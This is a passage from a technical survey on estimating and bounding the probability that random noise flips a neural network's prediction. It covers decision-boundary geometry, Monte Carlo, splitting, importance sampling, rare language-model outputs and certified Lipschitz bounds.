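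The half-space model predicts the distance to an error within a factor of two, even though the networks have thousands of inputs, but it is much less accurate at predicting a small P. Calculating the risk from the distance to the frog error underestimates it by a factor of about 60, or 600 if the true rate is 2.1%. For the panda, the same calculation overestimates the risk of the label "miniature poodle" by a factor of nine.

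When Ford and colleagues let the search end at any wrong label, it found a closer error for the panda, "indri" (a species of lemur), at a distance of 0.024. If the boundary at that distance were flat, 38% of noisy copies would be labelled "indri". They report only the share labelled "miniature poodle", so the example supports a half-space for that label but not necessarily for "indri".

Averaging misclassified images gives better evidence against a region that surrounds the input. For the CIFAR-10 example in the appendix, Ford and colleagues averaged many noisy images that the network had mislabelled. If these images had been evenly spread around the original, their noise would have cancelled out and the average would have been almost identical to the original. Instead, the average was 0.33 away from it, compared with typically about 2.8 for the individual images, and the network still mislabelled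 the average. This is what one would expect if the misclassified images all lay on the same side of the original, as they do in a half-space, but the result is for a single image.

### How training changes the shape

Adversarial training generates inputs altered to change the network's label and trains the network to classify them correctly. In Ford's comparison, both adversarial training and training on noisy images increased the distance to the nearest decision boundary and the amount of noise the network could tolerate. Adversarial training increased the distance more, while noise training increased the noise tolerance more.

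The adversarially trained network deviated most from the half-space line. Its distances to the decision boundary were greater than expected from its noise tolerance, so the flat-boundary formula underestimates P for such a network. An engineer who measured only the gain in distance would overestimate how much the training had reduced the risk from noise.

This seems to conflict with evidence that adversarial training makes boundaries flatter. In *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) review measurements of the loss, the number that training reduces, around individual images. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the loss curves strongly in a few directions and hardly at all in most others. They argue that random noise is mostly harmless because it rarely has a large component in the curved directions. After adversarial training, the loss curves much less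 in those directions.

The two findings are compatible if an input has several flat boundaries around it. Suppose each of the nine rival labels in CIFAR-10 has a flat boundary at the same distance from the input, and the shortest paths to these boundaries are at right angles to each other. The total risk is then 1% when each boundary is 3.06σ away, whereas a single boundary gives the same risk at 2.33σ. Adversarial training could produce this arrangement if it pushes the nearest boundaries back until several are about equally far away. Ford and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

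One adversarially trained network for classifying MNIST digits does not fit the half-space model at all. It resists small changes to every pixel, apparently because it has learned to convert pixels to black or white. In Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, it labelled only 78.2% of the digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Thresholding removes small changes, but noise large enough to push a pixel across the threshold can have a much greater effect.

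Ford and colleagues also suggest using noise to check claims of adversarial robustness. Several published defences had appeared to work only because they prevented search algorithms from finding errors, and none of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. However, this check can also wrongly reject a defence. The MNIST network really did resist small changes, even though its performance in noise got worse.

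### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

Some limits on the misclassified region hold for every classifier. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality concerns how quickly the probability grows when a region expands by a distance ε in all directions. If noise lands in the region with probability P, then

Pr(a noisy copy is within ε of the region) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(P) + ε/σ).

For a half-space, the two sides are equal. Any other region with the same P gains at least as much probability when it expands. If P is below ½, choosing ε so that the right-hand side equals ½ gives

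median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error ≤ −σ · Φ⁻¹(P).

With noise of standard deviation σ = 0.1 and an error probability of P = 1%, at least half of all noisy copies of the input are within 0.23 of a misclassified point, whatever the network's architecture or training.

This is the same number as in the flat-boundary formula, but it bounds the distance to the nearest error from a typical noisy copy, not from the nominal input. Suppose an image has 784 pixels and the classifier misclassifies exactly the inputs more than 29.6σ from it. P is then 1%. A typical noisy copy is 28σ from the nominal input, so it is about 1.6σ from an error, within the bound of 2.33σ. Errors in noise therefore don't prove that the nominal input has an adversarial example nearby. That conclusion also requires evidence about the region's shape, such as Ford's half-space test.

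To measure how close networks come to the bound, Ford and colleagues drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and searched for the error nearest to each copy. For all five networks, the median distances were close to the maximum under the inequality. The median distance in the ball example is only about 70% of the maximum, so the measurements are more consistent with a half-space than with a region that surrounds the input. An exact search would give stronger evidence, because a search that misses the nearest errors overestimates the distances and moves them towards the bound.

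### Errors on two concentric spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies a similar question with artificial data. Each data point lies on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to identify which one. The data distribution replaces the noise distribution, so the error rate is the share of random data points that the network mislabels.

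A network trained on 50 million points in 500 dimensions made no errors on 20 million new ones. Yet a search along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Errors can be rare and still lie close to a typical point on the sphere. By a theorem, the average distance from a point on the sphere to the nearest error is greatest, for a given error rate, when the errors form a cap, the part of the sphere that a plane cuts off. Gilmer and colleagues approximate this maximum by Φ⁻¹(1 − error rate)/√n, where n is the number of dimensions. In 500 dimensions, it is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and only 0.23 for one in 10 million. They measured the average distance for 60 networks, covering three architectures and five training-set sizes, and it was always close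 to the maximum.

One architecture has a decision boundary with a known formula, an ellipsoid with 500 axes. After training on a million points, the ellipsoid had the wrong length along most of its axes, but 20 million random tests found no errors. A random point has a small component along every axis, so the effects of axes that are too long and too short largely cancel. The risk can therefore be small even when the boundary is wrong in many directions. An attacker can avoid this cancellation by moving the point towards a single faulty axis.

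The theorem assumes that the data is spread evenly over a sphere, which isn't true of real images. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical half-space of errors for MNIST that contained 1% of the images but was an average distance of 6.59 from them. For a trained network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to the nearest error was only 1.3. The data would have allowed errors to be much farther away, so something else, such as the network or its training, must have made them so close.

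More recent results are also hard to explain with theories based on the data distribution. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) reduced photographs to several resolutions and tested a range of network architectures on them. Adversarial examples became easier to construct as the number of pixels grew. But the images of each class also occupied a rapidly shrinking share of the input space, contrary to the assumptions of most theories that explain adversarial examples by high-dimensional geometry. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

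### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The half-space tests by Fawzi, Franceschi, Ford and their colleagues used network architectures from 2016 or earlier. Newer studies measure other aspects of the boundary, so they only partly show whether these results still hold.

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) models the errors around an image as a cap on a sphere, the shape that a half-space produces among changes of equal length. It tests this by gradually rotating a random change towards an adversarial direction. For most inputs, accuracy fell abruptly at a certain angle, as the cap model predicts. A small group of inputs close to the boundary had more gradual transitions and were vulnerable even to random changes.

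A half-space and a narrow cone of errors would both produce an abrupt fall, so the angle at which the label switches is more informative about the region's shape. If a change is ten times as long as d, a flat boundary makes the label switch at 84 degrees from the shortest path, after the change has rotated only about 6 degrees from a typical random direction. With a narrow cone, the change would have to rotate much further before the label switched.

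Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, measure how much boundary surface lies near an input. Less surface was associated with higher accuracy in convolutional networks, but the relationship was less consistent in fully connected networks. A small amount of surface is consistent with a smooth, nearly flat boundary, but it could also surround a small pocket of errors, so this measurement can't replace a comparison of distance and P.

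*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) measures curvature directly and again finds that adversarial training makes boundaries more linear. It also reports that, across architectures and datasets, boundaries are close to natural inputs within large subspaces. This does not necessarily mean that errors surround the input, because a single flat boundary can also be close in many directions. If a flat boundary is at distance d from the input, it can be within 10d along as many as 100 orthogonal directions. A direction reaches the boundary within 10d if its cosine with the normal is at least 1/10, and the squares of these cosines add up to at most 1. It would therefore take more than 100 such directions to rule out a single flat boundary.

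## Estimating the probability by sampling

P usually has no formula when the classifier is a trained network, but anyone who can run the network can estimate P. Plain Monte Carlo sampling draws N inputs from the noise distribution, classifies each one, and counts the number k whose label differs from the reference label. The estimate of P is k/N.

The estimate varies from run to run because the draws are random. Its relative error, which is its standard deviation divided by P, is

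√((1 − P) / (NP)).

For the fog rule at a reading of 40, where P is 2.3%, 1,000 draws give a relative error of 21%. Halving the error takes four times as many draws. Small probabilities take many draws to estimate because a relative error of 10% requires about 100 label changes. If P is 10⁻⁶, observing that many takes about 10⁸ draws.

If no draw changes the label, the estimate of P is zero, but the true value may be higher. The chance of seeing no change in N draws is (1 − P)ᴺ, which falls to 5% when P is about 3/N, so 3/N is an approximate upper limit on P with 95% confidence. After 1,000 draws without a change, this limit is 0.3%.

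Showing that P is below a tolerance can take far fewer draws than measuring it. For a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, 3 million draws without a label change are enough. However, a classifier that meets the tolerance can still fail this test. If its true P is half the tolerance, 3 million draws have a 78% chance of producing at least one label change.

### Rarity and dimension

The relative error of plain sampling depends only on P and N, not on the number of input dimensions. If P is 2.3% for both a single sensor reading and an image of 784 pixels, 1,000 draws give a relative error of 21% for both. The error formula therefore doesn't support Scher and Trügler's view that plain sampling, which they use in their experiments, is unsuitable for inputs with many dimensions. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021) obtain the same dependence on P in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, which covers crash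 tests for automated vehicles, and identify rarity as the obstacle.

The objection does apply to Schweimer and Scher's box method for decision trees, because the number of boxes multiplies with every added input. More inputs can also make each evaluation slower and the noise harder to describe, since a full covariance matrix for 784 pixels has 307,720 separate entries. But once the noise distribution is fixed, the number of draws needed for a given relative error depends only on P.

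Plain sampling often works well for estimating the average of P over a test set. As Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023) point out in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, a few unstable inputs dominate that average, so it is rarely tiny. But P for a single stable input can be far too small to estimate this way.

### Adaptive multi-level splitting

Splitting replaces one rare event with a series of more common ones. Before a noisy input's margin can reach zero, it has to exceed lower levels. For levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = 0,

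P = Pr(s ≥ L₁) · Pr(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) · … · Pr(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L_{K−1}).

If each factor is 10%, six of them give a P of 10⁻⁶, and a modest sample can estimate each factor. Webb and colleagues use an adaptive version, which chooses the levels as it runs:

1. Draw N inputs from the noise distribution.
2. Calculate every input's margin and set the level so that a share ρ of the inputs, usually 10%, reach it. If this level would be above zero, use zero.
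3. Multiply the running estimate, which starts at 1, by the share of inputs that reach the level.
4. Discard the inputs below the level and draw N copies at random from the rest.
5. Move each copy M times at random without letting it fall below the level.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the level is zero.

With the fog rule at a reading of 30 and normal noise with a standard deviation of 5, an ideal run has five levels:

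| Level, as a sensor reading | Margin | Share of inputs that reach it | Running estimate of P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36.4 | −13.6 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 41.6 | −8.4 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 45.5 | −4.5 | 10% | 0.001 |
| 48.6 | −1.4 | 10% | 0.0001 |
| 50 | 0 | 31.7% | 0.0000317 |

Step 5 moves the copies because step 4 leaves many of them identical. The moves follow the Metropolis–Hastings method, a standard way of sampling from a distribution that is hard to draw from directly. For each move, the program proposes a nearby input and rejects it if its margin is below the current level. Otherwise, it accepts the proposed input if the noise density there is higher than at the current input. If the density is lower, it accepts with a probability equal to the proposed input's density divided by the current input's density. After enough moves, the copies are distributed like fresh draws from the noise whose margins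 are at or above the level.

If errors were impossible, the algorithm would never stop on its own, because the level would keep rising without reaching zero. Webb and colleagues therefore choose a minimum probability, P_min. The running estimate can only fall, so once it is below P_min, the final estimate would be too, and the program stops and returns zero. A result of zero may mean that errors are impossible or only that they are extremely rare. When the estimate is positive, the algorithm has found inputs that produce the error, which proves that errors exist.

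### Tests on networks

Webb and colleagues first tested splitting on problems that formal verification had already solved. A small network with six inputs predicts whether two cars will collide, and a benchmark lists 500 properties that the network should satisfy. The network can violate 172 of them but not the other 328. With 10,000 inputs, 1,000 moves per level and ρ = 0.1, splitting found violations of all 172 and returned zero for the rest.

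Plain sampling with 10¹⁰ draws per property missed eight of the rarest violations, because that many draws can only rule out probabilities above about 3 · 10⁻¹⁰. The two methods gave closely matching estimates for the more common violations.

A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling. This comparison overstates splitting's speed advantage for common violations, because plain sampling always used 10¹⁰ draws. About 10,000 draws are enough to measure a probability of 1% with a relative error of 10%.

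On image classifiers, the number of random moves mattered more. For a small MNIST network, 250 moves per level gave acceptably accurate estimates, and 1,000 gave highly accurate ones. The CIFAR-10 network, which has about four times as many inputs, needed more moves for similar accuracy, especially when errors were rare. Splitting took a few minutes per estimate for these networks, compared with around 20 minutes for plain sampling.

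The largest network had about 2 million parameters and classified images from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate, compared with about an hour for 5 million plain draws. The two methods agreed where Webb and colleagues could compare them, but this is little evidence that splitting is accurate for probabilities too small for plain sampling to measure.

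They also used splitting to follow the effects of a training method that aims to make networks provably robust. They trained an MNIST network normally for 100 epochs, or passes through the training data, and then for another 100 with the robust method. The robust training covered changes of up to 0.1 in each pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. They then estimated P for 50 test images under uniform noise of three sizes:

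- At 0.1, most images already had a negligible P before robust training.
- At 0.2, P fell during robust training.
- At 0.3, P began to rise again after about 20 epochs.

Robust training against small changes therefore did not reliably protect the network against larger ones. The proof method could not have revealed this, because it ran out of memory at 0.2 and 0.3, and even at 0.1 for the first part of training.

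Where both methods worked, they bounded the share of images with no errors from opposite sides. The proof method certifies only images with no errors but may miss some of them, so the share it certifies is a lower bound. Splitting returns zero for every image with no errors, but also for images whose errors are too rare to find, so the share with an estimate of zero is an upper bound. The cutoff P_min was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, in this experiment.

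### When splitting is worth the cost

The random moves account for nearly all the computation in splitting, because each proposed move requires an evaluation of the network. With K levels, the total is about N · M · K evaluations. The settings for the collision network give 10 million evaluations per level.

The estimate's accuracy also depends on the number of levels. If the moves produce perfectly independent inputs, each level adds (1 − ρ)/(ρN) to the squared relative error. This gives the following comparison for 10,000 inputs, 1,000 moves and ρ = 0.1:

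| P | Evaluations for splitting | Relative error at best | Plain draws for the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 30 million | 5% | 370,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 60 million | 7% | 190 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 90 million | 9% | 120 billion |
| 10⁻¹² | 120 million | 10% | 93 trillion |

Splitting takes less computation than plain sampling only if P is below about 4 in a million. Using 100 moves instead of 1,000, which made little difference for the collision network, would raise the threshold to about 6 in 100,000. Changing N doesn't affect the threshold, because ten times as many inputs take ten times as much computation with either method and reduce the squared error by the same factor.

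Plain sampling is therefore the better choice for a tolerance of 1% or 0.1%. It is also easier to run in parallel because its draws are independent, while the moves in splitting must happen one after another.

### A yes-or-no test with two inputs

Checking only whether P is below a tolerance may take much less computation than estimating P. In 2021, Tit and colleagues used a variant of splitting that repeatedly discards the input with the lowest margin, replaces it with a copy of another, and moves the copy t times. With ideal moves, the number of replacements before all margins are positive has a Poisson distribution with mean N · ln(1/P), so rarer errors take more replacements on average.

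The user chooses a critical probability and an acceptable chance of wrongly certifying a network whose P is higher. The program calculates a limit on the number of replacements and certifies the network if the lowest margin is still negative when it reaches that limit. With two inputs, a critical probability of 10⁻¹⁰ and a 1% chance of wrong certification, the limit is 64 replacements. At 40 moves per replacement, the test takes at most about 2,600 evaluations. Plain sampling would need 30 billion draws without a misclassification to support a similar claim at 95% confidence.

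The low cost makes the test imprecise. For these settings, the Poisson distribution gives the following chances of certification:

| True P | Chance that the test certifies the network |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.07% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.7% |
| 10⁻¹² | 13% |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 75% |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 99.9% |

A network 100 times safer than required would fail the test 87% of the time. Two inputs are also too few for a useful estimate of P. Each replacement halves the estimate, and the number of replacements typically varies by about seven when P is 10⁻¹⁰, so the estimate is often wrong by a factor of 100. Using more inputs would make both the test and the estimate more precise, but would require proportionally more computation.

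Tit and colleagues compared the test with formal verification on 225 cases from the aircraft collision-avoidance system, using a critical probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. The test certified all 107 cases that the verifier had proved safe. It also certified nine cases in which the verifier had found errors, and ten repeated runs gave the same results. They conclude that the critical probability was not low enough. If P was below 10⁻⁵⁰ in those nine cases, the certificates were correct by the test's standard. But the error guarantee holds only in the limit of many moves, and 40 moves per replacement may have been too few to reach some errors.

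On ImageNet, with a critical probability of 10⁻¹⁵, the test needed only about 1,000 to 1,500 evaluations per image on average. It certified 50% to 81% of the images, depending on the network and the size of the noise.

### Moves that follow the gradient

Random moves become inefficient when there are many inputs because almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to the one that raises the margin fastest. That direction is the gradient, the list of the margin's slopes with respect to each input, and a program can calculate it for a neural network with little compute.

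Splitting can't make direct use of the gradient because its levels are all-or-nothing. Above the current level, the target density is just the noise density, which contains no information about where the margin is higher. In 2023, Tit and colleagues therefore replaced the levels with a smooth weight,

exp(−β · max(−s(x), 0)).

When β is zero, every input has a weight of 1, so the target is the original noise distribution. As β increases, inputs with a negative margin lose weight until only misclassified inputs remain. The average weight under the noise distribution falls from 1 to P, and the program estimates P as a product of ratios, much as splitting multiplies its shares.

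Because the weight is smooth, the program can use the gradient to propose moves towards higher margins. Langevin sampling takes a single step along the gradient of the target's log density and adds random noise. Hamiltonian sampling gives each input a momentum and follows its path for several steps. Both methods then accept or reject the result in a way that preserves the target distribution.

Tit and colleagues tested the methods on an MNIST digit with uniform noise of up to 0.15 per pixel, where P was about 2.7 · 10⁻¹⁶. Webb's splitting needed at least 500 moves per level to reach that value on average, while Hamiltonian sampling needed about ten. With fewer moves, splitting greatly underestimated P. The same happened on ImageNet with the MobileNetV2 network, where P was about 3.2 · 10⁻¹¹. For ResNet18, also on ImageNet, P was about 1.1 · 10⁻⁸, and splitting estimated it as zero even at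 the largest settings tested.

These reference values came from long runs of the new method, so they are not independent. An independent check would have been practical for a larger noise size on MNIST, where P was about 1.7 · 10⁻⁷, since 600 million plain draws would give a relative error of 10%. Gradient methods also require a model whose scores change smoothly almost everywhere, which rules out random forests.

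Underestimates from too few moves are a serious problem for safety tests because they make a network look more robust than it is. A user can increase the number of moves until the estimate stops rising. A stable estimate is good evidence that the copies have spread out, but they may still have missed a failure region.

### Importance sampling and line sampling

Importance sampling makes errors more common by drawing inputs from a different distribution q, and then corrects for the change. Each draw receives the weight p(x)/q(x), the ratio of its density under the real noise to its density under q. The estimate is the average

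P ≈ (1/N) · Σ 1{s(xᵢ) ≥ 0} · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

For the fog rule at a reading of 30, q could be the same bell curve centred on the threshold of 50. Half of the draws then trigger a false warning, and their small weights reduce the estimate to 0.0000317. About 450 draws are enough for a relative error of 10%, compared with more than 3 million for plain sampling.

The point on a network's decision boundary nearest to the input is a natural centre for q, and adversarial search algorithms are designed to find such points. Tit and Furon use adversarial attacks to guide importance sampling in this way and report accurate estimates on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They acknowledge that the method depends on how well the attack works and that it can't handle inputs as large as ImageNet photographs.

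Importance sampling can fail in high dimension even though plain sampling doesn't. Suppose q has the same centre as the noise, but its standard deviation is 10% too large in every coordinate. The average squared weight is 1.0154 with one input, but with 784 inputs it is 1.0154 raised to the power 784, or about 160,000. A few draws with huge weights then dominate the average. Moving the centre of q without changing its spread avoids this problem, because how much the weights vary then depends only on the length of the shift.

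Line sampling also uses an important direction, but it integrates along that direction exactly. For isotropic Gaussian noise, the program draws only the error's components perpendicular to the direction. From each point, it follows a line parallel to the direction and finds the distance c at which the label changes. If each line crosses the boundary once, P is the average of Φ(−c/σ).

With a flat boundary and the correct direction, every line gives the exact answer. In the earlier example, the boundary was 3σ away and curved towards the input in 100 sideways directions, and P was 0.62%. Estimates from individual lines would vary by about 20%, so averaging 100 lines would give a relative error of 2%. Each line takes several evaluations to find the crossing, but plain sampling would need about 400,000 draws for the same accuracy.

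### Missed failure regions

Importance sampling can give a precise-looking answer that is much too low. Suppose the fog program also returns "sensor fault" for any reading of 10 or less. At a reading of 30, both thresholds are four standard deviations away, so P is 0.0000633. If q is centred on 50, almost every misclassified draw is a false fog warning, because the chance of a draw at or below 10 is about 6 in 10¹⁶. The estimate will be about 0.0000317, half the true value, yet with 10,000 draws the calculated relative error will be only 2%.

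The missed region can account for most of the risk. If the "sensor fault" threshold were 15, only three standard deviations away, P would be 0.00138. The same sampler would still return about 0.0000317, which is 44 times too low.

In theory, the estimator is unbiased, because a draw from the missed region would have a weight large enough (about 26 billion at a reading of 10) to make up for all the underestimates. But nobody is likely to run the program long enough to see one. Arief and colleagues prove more generally that when two failure regions lie on opposite sides of the mean, a sampler centred on only one of them is very likely to underestimate P while its measured error looks acceptable.

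The demonstration used a two-dimensional problem with two important failure points and probabilities as low as 10⁻²⁴. A sampler using a single normal distribution found only one of the points. Its estimates were about 50% too low, although its calculated relative error was mostly below 5%. A mixture of two normal distributions performed well. Splitting also gave estimates that were 30% to 40% too low. It can lose a region if few of the copies there survive an early level, and small random moves may not be able to return to that region.

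The remedy is to centre part of the sampling distribution on every dominating point. Each dominating point is the most probable failure point in one part of the failure region, and together these parts cover the whole region. Bai, Huang and colleagues use these points for importance sampling in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*. Finding them all is practical for a small network but not for a large image classifier.

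For systems with an unknown boundary, Arief and colleagues train a small network to approximate the failure region from samples, then adjust the approximation until it is certain to contain every real failure. The calculated probability can therefore only be too high. This certainty assumes that any input more extreme in every coordinate than a failure is also a failure. The assumption is plausible for some vehicle tests, where harder braking by the car in front makes a crash more likely, but there is no reason to expect it to hold for pixels in a photograph.

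Plain sampling is a useful check on all these methods. In the example with a "sensor fault" threshold of 15, the importance sampler's estimate implies an average of 0.3 label changes in 10,000 plain draws, but the true average is about 14. Plain sampling would therefore reveal the missed region. If N draws show no label changes, they rule out only missed regions with a probability above about 3/N.

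### Extrapolating from a fitted normal distribution

Another approach avoids drawing failures at all. It fits a normal distribution to the margins of ordinary noisy inputs and calculates how much of that distribution is above zero. If the margins have mean m and standard deviation v, the estimate is

P ≈ Φ(m/v).

If zero is five standard deviations above the mean, the estimate is 2.9 · 10⁻⁷. With 1,000 draws, random error typically changes this estimate by less than a factor of two. Plain sampling would usually need several million draws to observe one failure.

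The result depends on the assumption that the margins follow a normal distribution far beyond the observed values. This assumption holds for a linear margin function with normal noise, but it fails badly in Breitung's example, where the margin function is x₁x₂ − 4.5. The margins there have a mean of −4.5 and a standard deviation of 1, so the fitted distribution gives a P of 0.00034%. The true value is 0.187%, about 550 times as high.

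A statistical test on the observed margins would reject a normal distribution in that case, because the product of two normal variables has much heavier tails. Users can also transform skewed margins to make them look more normal before fitting. But neither step provides evidence about errors absent from the sample. Suppose a small pocket of errors contains 0.01% of the noise distribution, and the margins are otherwise normal. A sample of 1,000 draws has a 90% chance of missing the pocket. The margins would then pass the test, and the extrapolated P could be thousands of times too low.

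Extrapolation is reasonable for comparing similar predictions when there is independent evidence that the margin is nearly linear. It is a poor basis for a safety claim because it replaces missing observations with an assumption about the part of the distribution that the claim depends on.

### Rare outputs of language models

The same integral arises for language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. If it always chooses the highest-scoring token, that token plays the part of the label. For a target token t, the question is how often random input texts x make it the top choice:

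P_t = Pr(z_t(x) > max over i ≠ t of zᵢ(x)).

The texts come from a specified distribution instead of from noise around a nominal input. Only one output counts as a failure, whereas any wrong label counts as a misclassification. Texts are also discrete, so they can't be explored through arbitrarily small changes.

Wu and Hilton (2024) introduced this estimation problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They obtained reference probabilities for eight input distributions by running small models on 2³², or about 4.3 billion, random texts. Even this is barely enough for the rarest targets, since a token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ would appear only about four times, giving a relative error of 48%.

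"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tests two kinds of estimator. Importance sampling searches for texts that produce the target token and weights them to correct for the search. Quadratic logit decomposition uses the model's activations, the numbers it calculates just before it scores each possible next token. It splits each activation into a part that points towards the target token and a remainder, and combines every target part with every remainder. This produces n² artificial activations from n texts, but the method assumes that the two parts are independent.

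In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) apply splitting to the activations instead. Their margin is the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token. Splitting needs a probability distribution to draw activations from, so they fit one with heavier tails than the normal distribution. This adds a source of error, because even a perfect splitting run would give the probability under the fitted distribution, not the probability over real texts.

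Parulekar and Liu tested the estimators on models with one, two and four layers, for target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. For very rare tokens, importance sampling often found no text that produced the token, so it returned zero. Quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate the probabilities, most strongly for the rarest tokens. Splitting was closer to the correct values on average, but its errors varied more from token to token. Some of its estimates were far too low, which they attribute to the fitted distribution rather than to too few moves.

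Which estimator performs best depends on how one scores the errors. Ordinary squared error is almost useless here, because an estimate of zero for a probability of 10⁻⁶ has a squared error of only 10⁻¹². Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability P and an estimate P̂, it is

P/P̂ − ln(P/P̂) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low receives a penalty of 6.7, compared with 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero receives an infinite penalty. Wu and Hilton avoided infinite penalties by adjusting each method's estimates before scoring them, but the adjustment requires the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

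Parulekar and Liu propose a more general loss,

∫ from P to P̂ of (u − P) · (u + ε)^(−α) du,

which they rescale so that equal relative errors count about equally at any P. The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α sets the balance between underestimates and overestimates. With ε = 0, setting α to 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss, and 1.5 treats equal factors in either direction alike.

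With α at 1.5, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. With α at 2, quadratic logit decomposition did better than splitting because its errors were mostly overestimates. Someone looking for possible catastrophic failures might prefer overestimates, but someone with limited time to investigate false alarms might not.

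The choice of ε also affects the comparison. With α at 1.5 and the value of ε used in the main comparison, an estimate of zero for a true probability of 10⁻⁶ receives a penalty of over 1,000, compared with about 3 for an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten. A method that occasionally returns zero will therefore score badly, even if its other estimates are accurate.

A difference in scoring may help explain an apparent conflict with the earlier results. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* reports that Wu and Hilton found importance sampling performed best. Their adjustment could turn an estimate of zero into a positive number before scoring, whereas Parulekar and Liu's loss penalises the unadjusted zero.

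*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* describes a way to estimate failures in whole responses instead of single tokens. The method measures the failure rate of interpolated versions of a model, where failures are common, and extrapolates to the rare failures. The extrapolation relies on the logarithm of the failure rate being approximately linear in the degree of interpolation. This relationship was found empirically and may not hold in other settings.

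## Proven upper bounds on the probability

Splitting and importance sampling can severely underestimate P without warning. For this reason, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, decided against Webb's splitting method, which appeared to lack formal guarantees. A safety case may need an upper bound on P instead of an estimate. Such a bound can hold with a stated confidence or with certainty.

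A confidence bound is calculated from random samples. If 10,000 randomly drawn noisy inputs produce no label change, then P, the probability that noise changes the label, is at most 0.092% with 99.99% confidence. This confidence level means that if P were above 0.092%, the chance of seeing no label changes in 10,000 inputs would be less than 0.01%. A bound that holds with certainty is calculated from the network's weights and the noise distribution, so it doesn't depend on which inputs are sampled.

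Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, call methods "sound" if their bounds are certain to hold and "probably sound" if they give confidence bounds. They prefer certainty for critical uses such as medicine and autonomous driving. But sampling needs only 2.25 times as many draws to reduce the chance of a misleading test from one in 10,000 to one in a billion. Neither kind of bound protects against a wrong noise distribution, which is often the greater danger. Sound methods have a clearer advantage when the tolerated probability of misclassification is so small that sampling would take billions of draws.

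### Why a certified distance says little about noise

Formal verifiers usually certify a distance within which the label cannot change. If that distance is 0.5 for a CIFAR-10 image, P is at most the probability that the noise is longer than 0.5. For σ = 0.1, the typical noise length is 5.54 and the chance of a length below 0.5 is less than one in 10²⁵⁰⁰, so the upper bound on P is practically 100%.

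To prove that P is at most 1% this way, the verifier would have to certify a distance of about 5.7, whereas 0.23 would be enough if the boundary were flat.

### A bound that does not worsen with dimension

A much better bound is available if the scores can't change too quickly. Define the lead as the reference label's score minus the highest rival score, which is −s(x). Let m be the average lead over all noisy inputs, and let L be a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much the lead can change per unit of distance. For isotropic Gaussian noise, a standard theorem on Gaussian concentration gives

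P ≤ exp(−m² / (2L²σ²)).

With m = 2, L = 1 and σ = 0.5, the bound is exp(−8), or about 0.03%. It doesn't depend on the number of inputs. With 3,072 inputs, the noise would have a typical length of 27.7, but most of it would have little effect on the lead, whose standard deviation is at most Lσ = 0.5.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality explains why the bound works. Let M be the median lead, so at least half of the noisy inputs have a lead of M or more. A misclassified input has a lead of zero or less, so it is at least M/L away from all of them. By the inequality, at least a share Φ(M/(Lσ)) of the noise is within that distance of the first group. Therefore,

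P ≤ Φ(−M / (Lσ)).

For a median of 2 and the same L and σ, the bound based on the median is 0.003%, about a tenth of the bound based on the mean. The median bound is exact when the margin function is linear.

Using either formula requires three pieces of information:

- **The noise.** It must be Gaussian. If its standard deviation varies with direction, the largest one takes the place of σ.
- **The mean or median lead under noise.** The lead at the nominal input is no substitute. If the lead were 2 minus the length of the error, it would be 2 at the nominal input and L would be 1, but with 3,072 inputs and σ = 0.5 the average lead would be about −25.7 and noise would almost always change the label.
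- **A valid limit L.** It must hold everywhere the noise can reach, not just near the nominal input.

The mean lead, m, is easy to estimate. With L = 1 and σ = 0.5, an average lead of 2.07 over 1,000 draws shows with 99.99% confidence that m is at least 2, so the 0.03% bound holds with the same confidence. If L were unknown, supporting the same bound by sampling would take about 27,000 draws, none of which changed the label.

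Cohen and colleagues report that methods for bounding L over the whole input space tend to be very loose for expressive networks, and that computing L exactly near one input is intractable in general. A loose value soon makes the bound on P useless because L is squared in the exponent. If the true L is 1, the bound on P rises from 0.03% to 14% when the smallest provable value is 2, and to 61% when it is 4.

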